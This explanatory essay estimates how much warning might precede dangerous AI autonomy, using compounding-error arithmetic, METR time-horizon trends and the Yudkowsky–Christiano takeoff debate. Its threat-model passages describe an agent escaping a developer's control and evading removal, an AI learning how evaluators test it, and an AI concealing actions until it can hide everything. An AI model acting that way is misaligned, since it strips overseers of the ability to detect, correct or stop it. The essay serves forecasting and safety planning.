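# Reliability Thresholds and Warning Time Before Dangerous AI Autonomy

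## What would count as a warning, and of what

In discussions of AI risk, warning time is the period between the first sign that AI systems are nearing a dangerous ability and the moment they have it. Its length matters because safeguards take time to build, and because AI developers' safety policies commonly tie stronger safeguards to capability test results. Forecasters disagree about how long it will be. Some expect very little warning because an agent that fails almost every long task may succeed at most of them after a modest gain in reliability, so the ability could arrive with a single new model. Others expect to see signs well in advance, such as rare successes, partial progress and success at steadily longer tasks.

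### Agents, long tasks and time horizons

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads its instructions and the state of its environment, chooses and takes an action, reads the result, and repeats. This lets it attempt tasks with many steps, though agents have been weakest at long tasks.

Suppose a family asks an agent to book flights, a hotel and a car for a holiday starting on 4 May, a task of perhaps sixty steps. At one step, the agent types 04/05 into an airline's website that puts the month first, so it buys tickets for 5 April. It doesn't notice the mistake in any later step, and the family has no holiday even though the agent got 59 of the 60 steps right. End-to-end success means completing the whole task without human help, so the agent scores zero on that measure. Its per-step reliability, the probability that it gets any one step right, was about 98%.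 The two measures can differ widely because the chances of error compound over a long task.

The usual measure of how well a model handles long tasks is its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in 2025, and its researcher David Rein described the method in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. People with the relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If nobody has attempted a task, METR estimates the time. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of several files probably holds a password, take seconds. Writing a short script to process a data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the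 hardest tasks, repairing a neural network whose internal word representations have been scrambled, takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent runs. An early METR figure for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since overtaken, was 4 hours and 50 minutes, meaning the model completed about half the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The 80% horizon is defined the same way but requires an 80% success rate, so it is shorter. The doubling time is the calendar time in which the frontier horizon doubles. Rein gave seven months since 2019 and, with very low confidence, four months since 2024.

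A model generation is one new frontier model together with the gap in time and capability between it and its predecessor. The case for short warning is that models go from almost never completing the dangerous task to usually completing it within a single generation.

### Three cases of dangerous autonomy, and the price of failing

Most of what people fear from autonomous agents involves their ability to carry out AI research without humans, run a long cyber operation, or sustain themselves outside their developers' control. How reliable an agent must be before any of these abilities is dangerous depends on the consequences of a failed attempt.

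An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at all of 100 independent attempts, and so a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 95%. If failure has almost no consequences for the agent and one success is enough, an agent that fails 99% of the time is already reliable enough. On such a task, the rare success is itself the danger, so any warning has to come before it.

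How much retrying helps depends on whether attempts are independent. A 1% average success rate over many computer networks may mean that the agent has a 1% chance of getting into each network on every attempt. Or the agent may get into one network in a hundred every time and never get into the others, because they contain a blocking step, a required step that the agent almost always fails. Retrying against a chosen network helps in the first case but is useless in the second, unless that network happens to be the weak one. An attacker who does not care which network is breached can do well in both cases.

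Now suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has probability *d* of ending the campaign because someone notices and shuts the agent out. If nothing else stops the attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), which is the probability that an attempt succeeds divided by the probability that it either succeeds or gets the agent shut out.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Eventual success at 1% per attempt | at 10% per attempt | at 50% per attempt |
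|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

An agent that succeeds in 1% of its attempts already has an even chance of succeeding eventually if failures almost never end the campaign. If every failure ends it, the agent becomes a serious threat only once it succeeds often, and people have time to act while its success rate rises from 1% to 50%.

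AI research without people is the case METR worries about most. Rein described the fear as a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems supply most of the labour behind it. One organisation might pull far ahead of everyone else, and the developer's reasons for thinking its system safe might stop being valid before anyone noticed, for instance because the system had learned how its evaluators test it. He added that compute and data may limit progress however much labour AI supplies. Retrying is mostly easy in this kind of research. A failed experiment on a small model uses some computing time and alarms nobody, and the developer wants the agent to succeed, so it can let the agent make hundreds of attempts and keep the best. But the developer needs a person or an automatic score to identify the best result, which is easy for a faster training program and hard for a judgement about which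 line of research to pursue. A full-scale training run is also too expensive to repeat a hundred times.

A long cyber operation means breaking into an organisation, moving through its network and reaching some goal there over days or weeks, without human direction. The security incidents of 2026 were of this kind. An attacker loses almost nothing when a probe of thousands of outside machines for a known weakness fails. Inside a well-defended network, a clumsy move can set off an alert, after which the defenders close the hole and the next attempt is harder. A low success rate is therefore dangerous when a criminal will take any victim, but much less so when the target is one particular power company.

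To sustain itself outside its developer's control, an agent would have to get a copy of itself running on computers the developer cannot switch off, pay for them, and keep going when people try to remove it. The agent risks the most on its first attempt. If it tries to copy itself out of a monitored laboratory and fails, it leaves traces, and the developer can shut it down and tighten the controls. The developer cannot rely on this if the monitoring misses most failures, which makes *d* small. Nor can the developer rely on it after the first success, because several copies can then try different ways of earning money, and the loss of one does not stop the rest.

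So the success rate at which an AI becomes dangerous depends on the task. It may be near 1% for research experiments and indiscriminate hacking, and far higher for a first escape from a watchful developer.

### A sign that exists, a sign that someone sees, a sign that someone acts on

A precursor is an observable change that comes before the dangerous capability, such as the first success in several hundred attempts. The warning window runs from the first detectable precursor to the dangerous level, whether or not anyone detects the precursor. If an agent would succeed once in 300 runs and its testers run it ten times, they will probably miss it. They may also miss it because of weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to get the model to show its full ability. If they do see a success, their managers may attribute it to luck.

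Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) about the gap between seeing a danger and acting on it. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley reported in 1968. Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it, even when they were coughing. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. On Yudkowsky's reading, the students in company saw the same smoke but lacked permission to react without looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gives that permission because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

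The distinction affects how useful a long warning window is. Response time is the time needed to put safeguards or rules in place once people accept a warning. If a window lasts eighteen months, and testers take six months to notice the precursor and decision-makers take another nine to believe it, three months remain for the response. One remedy is the signpost, an observation that people decide in advance should change a forecast or trigger an action. Signposts are intended to provide the alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never exist.

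### Yudkowsky, Christiano and what each expects to see

Yudkowsky claimed that any signs of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would always be open to dispute. His evidence came largely from the history of invention. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. People further from the work would have been even more surprised, since the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed group knows. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative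 answers. He concluded that the field would stay about as uncertain as it then was until AGI was very close. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted the practical consequence, which is that people can either act despite the uncertainty or not act.

The historical cases were selected, and Yudkowsky granted that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. The essay also predates any systematic measure of agents, and a public graph of time horizons is better evidence than an inventor's hunch. But the graph has not ended the argument. Rein said that even METR's own staff disagree about how good current AI systems are, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

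Robin Hanson, an economist, argued for gradual change against Yudkowsky in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over Hanson's side of the debate. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He added that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would itself transform the economy and military power. Christiano counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern.

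He also offered a test, quoted by AI Impacts, that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is relative here. In a later comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post that criticises the test, a writer who is evidently Christiano worked through a simple case in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year began, AI output would have been just over 1% of human output. The commenter raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, mostly for worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast, and kept less than 10% for an abrupt leap.

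The two men debated this on a Discord server in September 2021, in an exchange that *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* summarises. Yudkowsky accepted that every dangerous system will have a predecessor but denied that this helps. He gave the example of the first self-sustaining nuclear pile, which was preceded an hour earlier by a pile that fell just short. A chain reaction that multiplies neutrons by 0.999 at each step dies out, while one that multiplies them by 1.001 grows, so a tiny change in the cause can produce a very different outcome. He also argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it does has reason to wait to act until it can hide everything. The same reasoning applies to tasks where failure exposes the agent. An agent that weighs this risk will not try until it expects to succeed, so nobody will see a run of failed attempts beforehand.

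Christiano replied that sudden jumps happen in fields that have received little investment. He said progress in the board game Go jumped when a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and that fewer such gains remain in a field where many firms already spend heavily. He also argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and people would have encountered the earlier system first. He complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out very little before the end. That is a fair criticism of the view as a forecast, though it does not make Yudkowsky wrong about the danger. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation in AI coding tools nor a massive leap within two would greatly surprise him.

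*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave reasons to take both men seriously. A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). That smooth trend can hide an abrupt change in the one skill that matters. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, while the 13-billion-parameter model did so about 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model about 80%.

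Applied to agents, Christiano's view implies that a model that usually completes a month-long cyber operation will follow models that sometimes completed one, or that usually completed a week-long one. Proxy measures, the finer-grained scores that testers use to anticipate end-to-end success, should rise from one generation to the next, and customers should already be paying for weaker agents that do similar work. Forecasts that extend these trends should be roughly right. On Yudkowsky's view, success rates may stay near zero for several generations and then jump, perhaps first in a prototype that only its developer has seen, while experts still disagree about what the earlier results meant.

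Both views allow for a precursor that seems obvious in hindsight, so finding one favours neither. A forecast counts for more if someone wrote it down beforehand, named the ability and the date, and left enough time to respond.

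## How a small gain in reliability turns failure into success

The argument that the warning would be short starts with how errors compound over many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing two steps is *p* × *p*, and its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, the agent booking the family's holiday would complete all sixty steps about 30% of the time.

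Solving *p*ⁿ = *s* for *n* gives the length of task that the agent completes at a chosen success rate *s*, which is *n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). The table uses both formulas, and its horizons are in steps rather than human working time.

| Per-step reliability | Average errors in 1,000 steps | End-to-end success at 1,000 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
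| 99.5% | 5 | 0.7% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the chance of an error at each step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

### One improvement, two graphs

Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases success at the 1,000-step task from about one run in 23,000 to more than one in three, even though the rise in reliability looks almost flat on a graph from 0 to 100%. The 99% agent makes an average of ten errors per run, so it almost never finishes a run without one. Halving the errors to five still leaves it failing more than 99% of the time. When the average falls to one error per run, as it does at 99.9% reliability, error-free runs become common.

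This change will seem sudden to people who look only at finished tasks, because they see two models that nearly always fail and then one that often succeeds. Scoring each step can reveal the improvement earlier, because the error rate has been falling all along and a single failed run provides 1,000 observations of step reliability but only one of end-to-end success.

Scoring steps is hard, though, because someone has to tell right steps from wrong ones, even when a step is a decision about which approach to try. The test also has to be long. Over 100 steps, a 99.5% agent and a 99.9% agent will both usually make no mistakes, but over 1,000 steps the better one succeeds about 55 times as often. The forecaster also has to assume that the formula holds at lengths nobody has tested. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both accept the table and still disagree about whether anyone would get a useful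 warning from it.

### A long task with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the horizon formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A 50% horizon of 64 steps requires a step accuracy of 98.9%. A horizon of 128 steps requires 99.5%, 256 steps requires 99.7%, and 512 steps requires 99.9%. Each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before, so steady exponential growth in task length looks like stagnation on a test of single steps.

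They then tested how long models can keep going on a task that doesn't require them to plan or to recall facts from training. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, on 100 sequences each, and told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

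All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of runs would still have been flawless by then. The first turn is slightly easier than the rest because the total starts at zero, but the models were also close to perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They struggled to do both while carrying a total forward. Reliability depends heavily on what each step involves. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up on the same Qwen3 family, reports that models could keep an accurate count when each turn only added one.

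Larger models lasted for more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, although four sizes per family are too few to establish a law. Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To test whether this was due to the length of the conversation or the model's own mistakes in it, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to include a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history had no errors, so length does some harm, but it fell further with every increase in the share of wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it occurs because a language model produces a likely continuation of its text, and after a string of errors, another error is likely.

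Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. When the Qwen3 models used their "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not prevent this decline, and asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results.

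The last experiment measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered directly could add up no more than about six. Among those that reasoned first, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, though all four are now old models. If each model's step accuracy were constant, the formula would give 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy would then produce an 18-fold difference in task length.

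Adding up numbers is very different from running a cyber operation, and the scoring treated any mistake as a failure, even if the model later corrected it. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs, already annotated by other researchers, from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. This is a rough estimate made by hand, but it suggests that the effect is not confined to arithmetic.

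### Where real agents depart from the formula

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that all steps are equally hard and that the agent never recovers. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that independent compounding is a "useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It found that outcomes looked more like two groups, with some runs going fine and others derailing completely. In one simulated vending-machine business, for example, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered.

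The amount of warning depends on whether these departures make the rise in success steeper or gentler. Under the formula, success at a 1,000-step task climbs from 1% to 50% as step reliability goes from 99.54% to 99.93%, a span of about 0.4 percentage points. A gentler rise would cover a wider span, giving people who measure step reliability more change to observe.

Success rises more steeply when reliability holds for a while and then drops. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by adding subtasks the agent cannot skip. Across more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, success stayed fairly stable or declined gradually as tasks first grew longer, then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after very small extensions, while success on operating-system and database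 tasks lasted longer. Constant reliability per step would not produce this pattern, because each added step would remove the same fraction of the remaining successes and the largest losses would come at the start.

If newer models reach the breaking point later in a task, a model that breaks just before the end will almost always fail and a slightly better one will usually succeed. The HORIZON curves cannot confirm this because they compare short tasks with long ones, not old models with new ones. Models may also have failed more on long tasks because the added subtasks were harder, rather than because they reached a breaking point. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning errors and forgotten instructions made up more of the failures as tasks grew, which fits either explanation.

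### Errors that come in bunches

The independence assumption also fails in another way, which has the opposite effect. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after an incorrect one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of the gap is probably due to task difficulty, since a hard task produces many errors whether or not one causes the next.

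For a given average step reliability, bunching makes success on long tasks more likely than the formula implies, because most of the errors land in runs that an earlier error has already spoiled. With the software-engineering figures, an agent gets about 95.2% of its steps right over a long run, and putting that average into the formula gives a 9% chance of 50 flawless steps. But until the agent makes its first error, each step has a 97% chance of being right, so the chance of 50 flawless steps is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%.

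Bunching therefore makes the success rate rise more gradually and the first successes appear earlier. If every first slip on the 1,000-step task leads to nine more, success climbs from 1% to 50% as average step reliability rises from about 95.4% to 99.3%. That is a gain of nearly four percentage points, compared with 0.4 without bunching.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks and found that some did worse on long tasks than compounding predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task amounts to four short ones, it should have succeeded at 33% of long tasks, but it managed 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues attributed the shortfall to errors that persist from step to step. Persistence alone cannot explain it, because persistence would produce more flawless runs if the reliability of each step stayed the same. Harder steps in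 the long tasks are a more likely cause.

Their strongest models also don't fit the claim that success decays faster than the formula. DeepSeek V3 succeeded at 92.9% of short tasks, which implies 74% for long ones, but it reached 84.8%. The factor of four is a loose assumption because Khanal and colleagues sorted tasks by how long they take people, and some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent.

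### Uneven tasks and uneven steps

An agent is usually better at some tasks than at others with the same number of steps, which also makes its success rate rise more gradually. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of a set of 1,000-step tasks and 99.1% right on the other half. Its average is 99.5%, for which the formula gives 0.7% success, but it would complete about 18% of the tasks, nearly all of them from the half it is better at. Testers would see those successes long before the agent could do the rest.

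*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on workflows in which an agent sends requests to other software, with up to 20 subtasks in a chain. On 20-subtask chains, the models' success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks. Uneven ability could explain some of the gap. The scoring could also contribute, because it checks the final answer and the earlier results that later work depends on, but not every subtask. An agent could therefore pass without completing all 20 subtasks, and efficient runs often took fewer than 20 actions. A forecaster who treats every subtask as essential will overestimate the effective length of the task.

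Steps within a task also differ in difficulty. If an agent is nearly certain to succeed at 990 steps of a 1,000-step task but succeeds at each of the other ten only 80% of the time, it completes the task about one time in ten. To complete it half the time, the agent has to improve on the ten hard steps from 80% to about 93%, which would be obvious to anyone testing those steps separately. The task's success rate rises more gradually than it would if all the steps were equally hard, because the task behaves like a short one. But if one of the ten is a blocking step, improvement on the others does nothing. Much of the difficulty in Wan and colleagues' longest chains was in delivering the answer. Excluding cases that no model passed, 77% of failed runs had put the software into the right final state and went wrong only at that point.

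### What happens after a mistake

In many real tasks, a wrong step can still be corrected. A programmer who introduces a bug and fixes it ten minutes later loses only ten minutes. If an agent has step reliability *p* and repairs a share *r* of its errors in time, the chance that a step does lasting damage is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent with 99% step reliability that repairs nine in ten errors will therefore do as well on the whole task as one with 99.9% step reliability that repairs none.

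If models repair a fixed share of their errors as they improve, the rise in success is gentler, since they start to succeed while step reliability is still visibly imperfect. If they get better at repairing errors while also making fewer, the rise is steeper than either improvement would produce alone. Suppose a new model raises step reliability from 99% to 99.5% and repairs 75% of its errors, where its predecessor repaired 50%. The error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired both halve, so lasting errors fall to a quarter of their previous rate. The success rate on a 1,000-step task rises from 0.7% to 29%. Without repair, the same gain in step reliability would have raised it only from 0.004% to 0.7%.

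Measured repair rates are low, which leaves a lot of room for this kind of jump. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a language model as a judge to mark errors made by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two tests of multi-turn tool use. Errors appeared in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps and fixed every error in only 14% of the runs that had any. Recovery was more common in *Locating Hidden Failures*, which covers a wider set of agents. About 30% of its runs with a first mistake still ended in success.

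*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. An agent with a constant error rate that averages about four lasting errors per run would also make its first at around that point, so the timing need not mean that early steps are especially dangerous. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in most of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. When agents did respond, they usually retried or changed the next action while keeping the false belief behind it, and no response fully removed the error.

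The sample contained only failed runs, so it left out any run that an agent had rescued and cannot show that the recovery rate is zero. An AI model annotated the runs, and no human has systematically checked its records. In the cases that allowed a comparison with an earlier human label, the model placed the error within one step of that label 59% of the time. The study is better evidence of how repair fails than of how often it fails. In these runs, the agents often had the information available but did not use it.

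Wang, Wen and colleagues also give a simple model, with invented numbers, of what would happen if agents learned to use it. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no repair, about 5% of runs are error-free after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, about 60% are error-free. The chance of making a new error is 3% in both cases, so a tester who counted only new errors would see no improvement. To predict the rise, the tester would also have to record how often agents repair their errors.

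## How long the rise from rare to usual success takes

Raising step reliability from 99% to 99.9% turns near-certain failure into frequent success. To estimate whether that rise will take three months or three years, a forecaster needs a measure of progress with a historical record and a formula that converts the measure into a success rate. METR's time horizon has such a record, and several formulas are available. They give similar success rates for tasks near an agent's horizon but very different ones for tasks far beyond it, where the precursors lie.

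### METR's trend

METR's method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. They tested models on about 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same pace as the 50% horizon, doubling about every seven months.

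Progress has since sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. In January 2026, METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks, with 31 long tasks instead of 14, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. Most recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, though the best models are now close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

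The older pace is still worth using in the calculation because recent results are consistent with it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded on 13% of real research tasks of four to eight hours in March 2026 and 35% in October. Under the simplest formula, this implies that their time horizon doubled in just over seven months.

### The window if failure is equally likely throughout

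That formula comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that the agent has not yet failed, and Ord measured the stretch in human working time. For a task of length *T* and a 50% horizon of *h*, the success rate is

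success = 2^(−*T*/*h*)

This is the compounding formula *p*ⁿ with human time in place of steps. The horizon acts like a half-life, since each further stretch of length *h* halves the number of runs that have not yet failed. This version doesn't require dividing the task into equal steps, because an hour of work carries the same risk whether it consists of six ten-minute jobs or sixty one-minute ones.

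If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. Ord checked this against METR's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had then tested. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged close enough given the noise. Across six agents, his curve seemed to fit about as well as METR's, but he compared them by eye and called for a formal test.

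Success is 1% when *T*/*h* is 6.64, because 2 to the power of 6.64 is 100, and 50% when *T*/*h* is 1. The horizon therefore has to grow 6.64-fold, or 2.7 doublings, for success to rise from 1% to 50%. This warning window lasts about 10 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 19 months if it doubles every 7 months.

Suppose the dangerous task is a cyber operation that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. An agent with a 24-hour horizon would complete it 1% of the time, one with a 48-hour horizon 10% of the time, and one with a 160-hour horizon 50% of the time. A longer task would delay the rise from 1% to 50% without changing how long it takes. If the task were twice as long, the rise would start 3.6 months later and still take ten months.

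Each doubling of the horizon replaces the success rate with its square root, so 1% becomes 10%, then 32%, then 56%. For indiscriminate hacking, a 1% success rate may already be dangerous, which would leave little warning. One doubling earlier, the agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and few testers would ever see that. For a first escape from a watchful developer, the dangerous level may be nearer 80%. Going from 50% to 80% takes another 1.6 doublings, which lengthens the window to about 16 months at the faster pace.

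### When the risk of failure falls during a task

Ord has since accepted that the hazard rate is probably not constant. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits the correction to Gus Hamilton, who reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This is a standard tool for studying how long things last, and it adds one number, *k*, to the formula:

success = 2^(−(*T*/*h*)^*k*)

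The hazard rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls over time when *k* is below 1, so in the second case an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model by a statistically significant margin, and that most values were close to 0.6. The value, and so the shape of the curve, hardly changed as models improved over the years. Newer models had longer horizons because their risk of failure was lower at every stage.

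With a lower *k*, success rises more slowly as the horizon grows, and going from 1% to 50% takes 2.73 divided by *k* doublings. With a *k* of 0.6, the horizon has to grow 23-fold, which takes 4.6 doublings, or 16 months at the faster pace. If the hazard rate fell only slightly during a task, with a *k* of 0.9, success would take about 11 months to rise that much.

Whether anyone can count on the extra six months depends on why the hazard rate falls. It may fall within each run, for instance because an agent makes fewer mistakes once it has understood the problem. Or it may fall only on average, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Agents fail the hard ones early, so the runs that last longest are mostly on easier tasks, and the average hazard rate falls even if the rate is constant within every task. Ord raised this second possibility in his first paper.

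If the second explanation is right, the 16 months apply to the collection of tasks as a whole, and each task would still go from 1% to 50% in about ten months. A forecaster worried about one operation should then plan on the shorter window. Successes on easier operations of the same length would still give some earlier notice, if the forecaster recognised them as a warning.

Hamilton estimated a *k* of about 0.37 for people. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent therefore does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, a *k* of 0.6 gives 6% success and a *k* of 0.37 gives 20%. An agent whose failures became more like a person's could triple its success on tasks that long without any change in its published horizon. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to show this change, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only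 average, but Hamilton's estimate of its *k* was similar to those for other agents. Ord was puzzled, and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy to tell.

### METR's own curve gives much longer windows

METR's S-shaped curve is a third formula, a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

success = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*h*)^*b*)

The slope *b* can be calculated from any model's two published horizons. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, raised to the power *b*, equals 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 and 15 minutes give a slope of 1.01, so doubling the horizon roughly doubles the odds of success. Going from odds of 1 to 99 up to even odds then takes 6.5 doublings, or about two years at the faster pace.

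More recent models have a flatter curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures give a slope of 0.58, so the rise from 1% to 50% success takes more than 11 doublings of the horizon.

| Formula | Growth in horizon from 1% to 50% success | Doublings | Window at 3.6 months per doubling | Window at 7 months per doubling |
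|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 6.6-fold | 2.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.9 | 8.2-fold | 3.0 | 11 months | 21 months |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 23-fold | 4.6 | 16 months | 32 months |
| Logistic, slope of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94-fold | 6.5 | 24 months | 46 months |
| Logistic, slope of Claude Opus 4.5 | 2,600-fold | 11.3 | 41 months | 79 months |

The last row is hard to believe because it implies that a model with a horizon of just under four minutes, about that of GPT-4 in 2023, would complete 1% of tasks that take a person four weeks. METR chose the curve to find the 50% point, and the method doesn't make it reliable at 1%.

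The slope is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a flat slope may reflect a few extra successes on long tasks rather than a real weakness on short ones. METR (2026) explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. If a model improves at tasks so long that it completes only a fifth of them, the whole curve flattens, and its 80% horizon, which METR called "kind of an afterthought", can fall even though the model has become no worse at short tasks.

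The formulas are hard to tell apart where METR has most of its data. On a task twice as long as an agent's horizon, the constant hazard rate gives 25% success, the Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 gives 35%, and the logistic curve with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope gives 33%. At ten times the horizon, the figures are 0.1%, 6% and 9%. At a hundred times, the constant hazard rate gives effectively zero, the Weibull curve about 1 in 60,000, and the logistic curve almost 1 in 100. To choose between them, a tester would need many runs on tasks far longer than the agent can usually manage. Those tasks are the most expensive to build and to time people on, and METR's set has very few of them for a frontier agent with a horizon of a day or more.

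Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull, because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He also noted that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. At the current pace, windows of 10 to 16 months are a safer basis for planning than the longer estimates, because those depend on early successes that nobody has demonstrated on tasks of this length.

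### Errors in the horizon move the start of the window

These windows depend on METR's figures being roughly right. An error that affects every model equally doesn't change the doubling time, so the window is just as long but opens earlier or later than expected.

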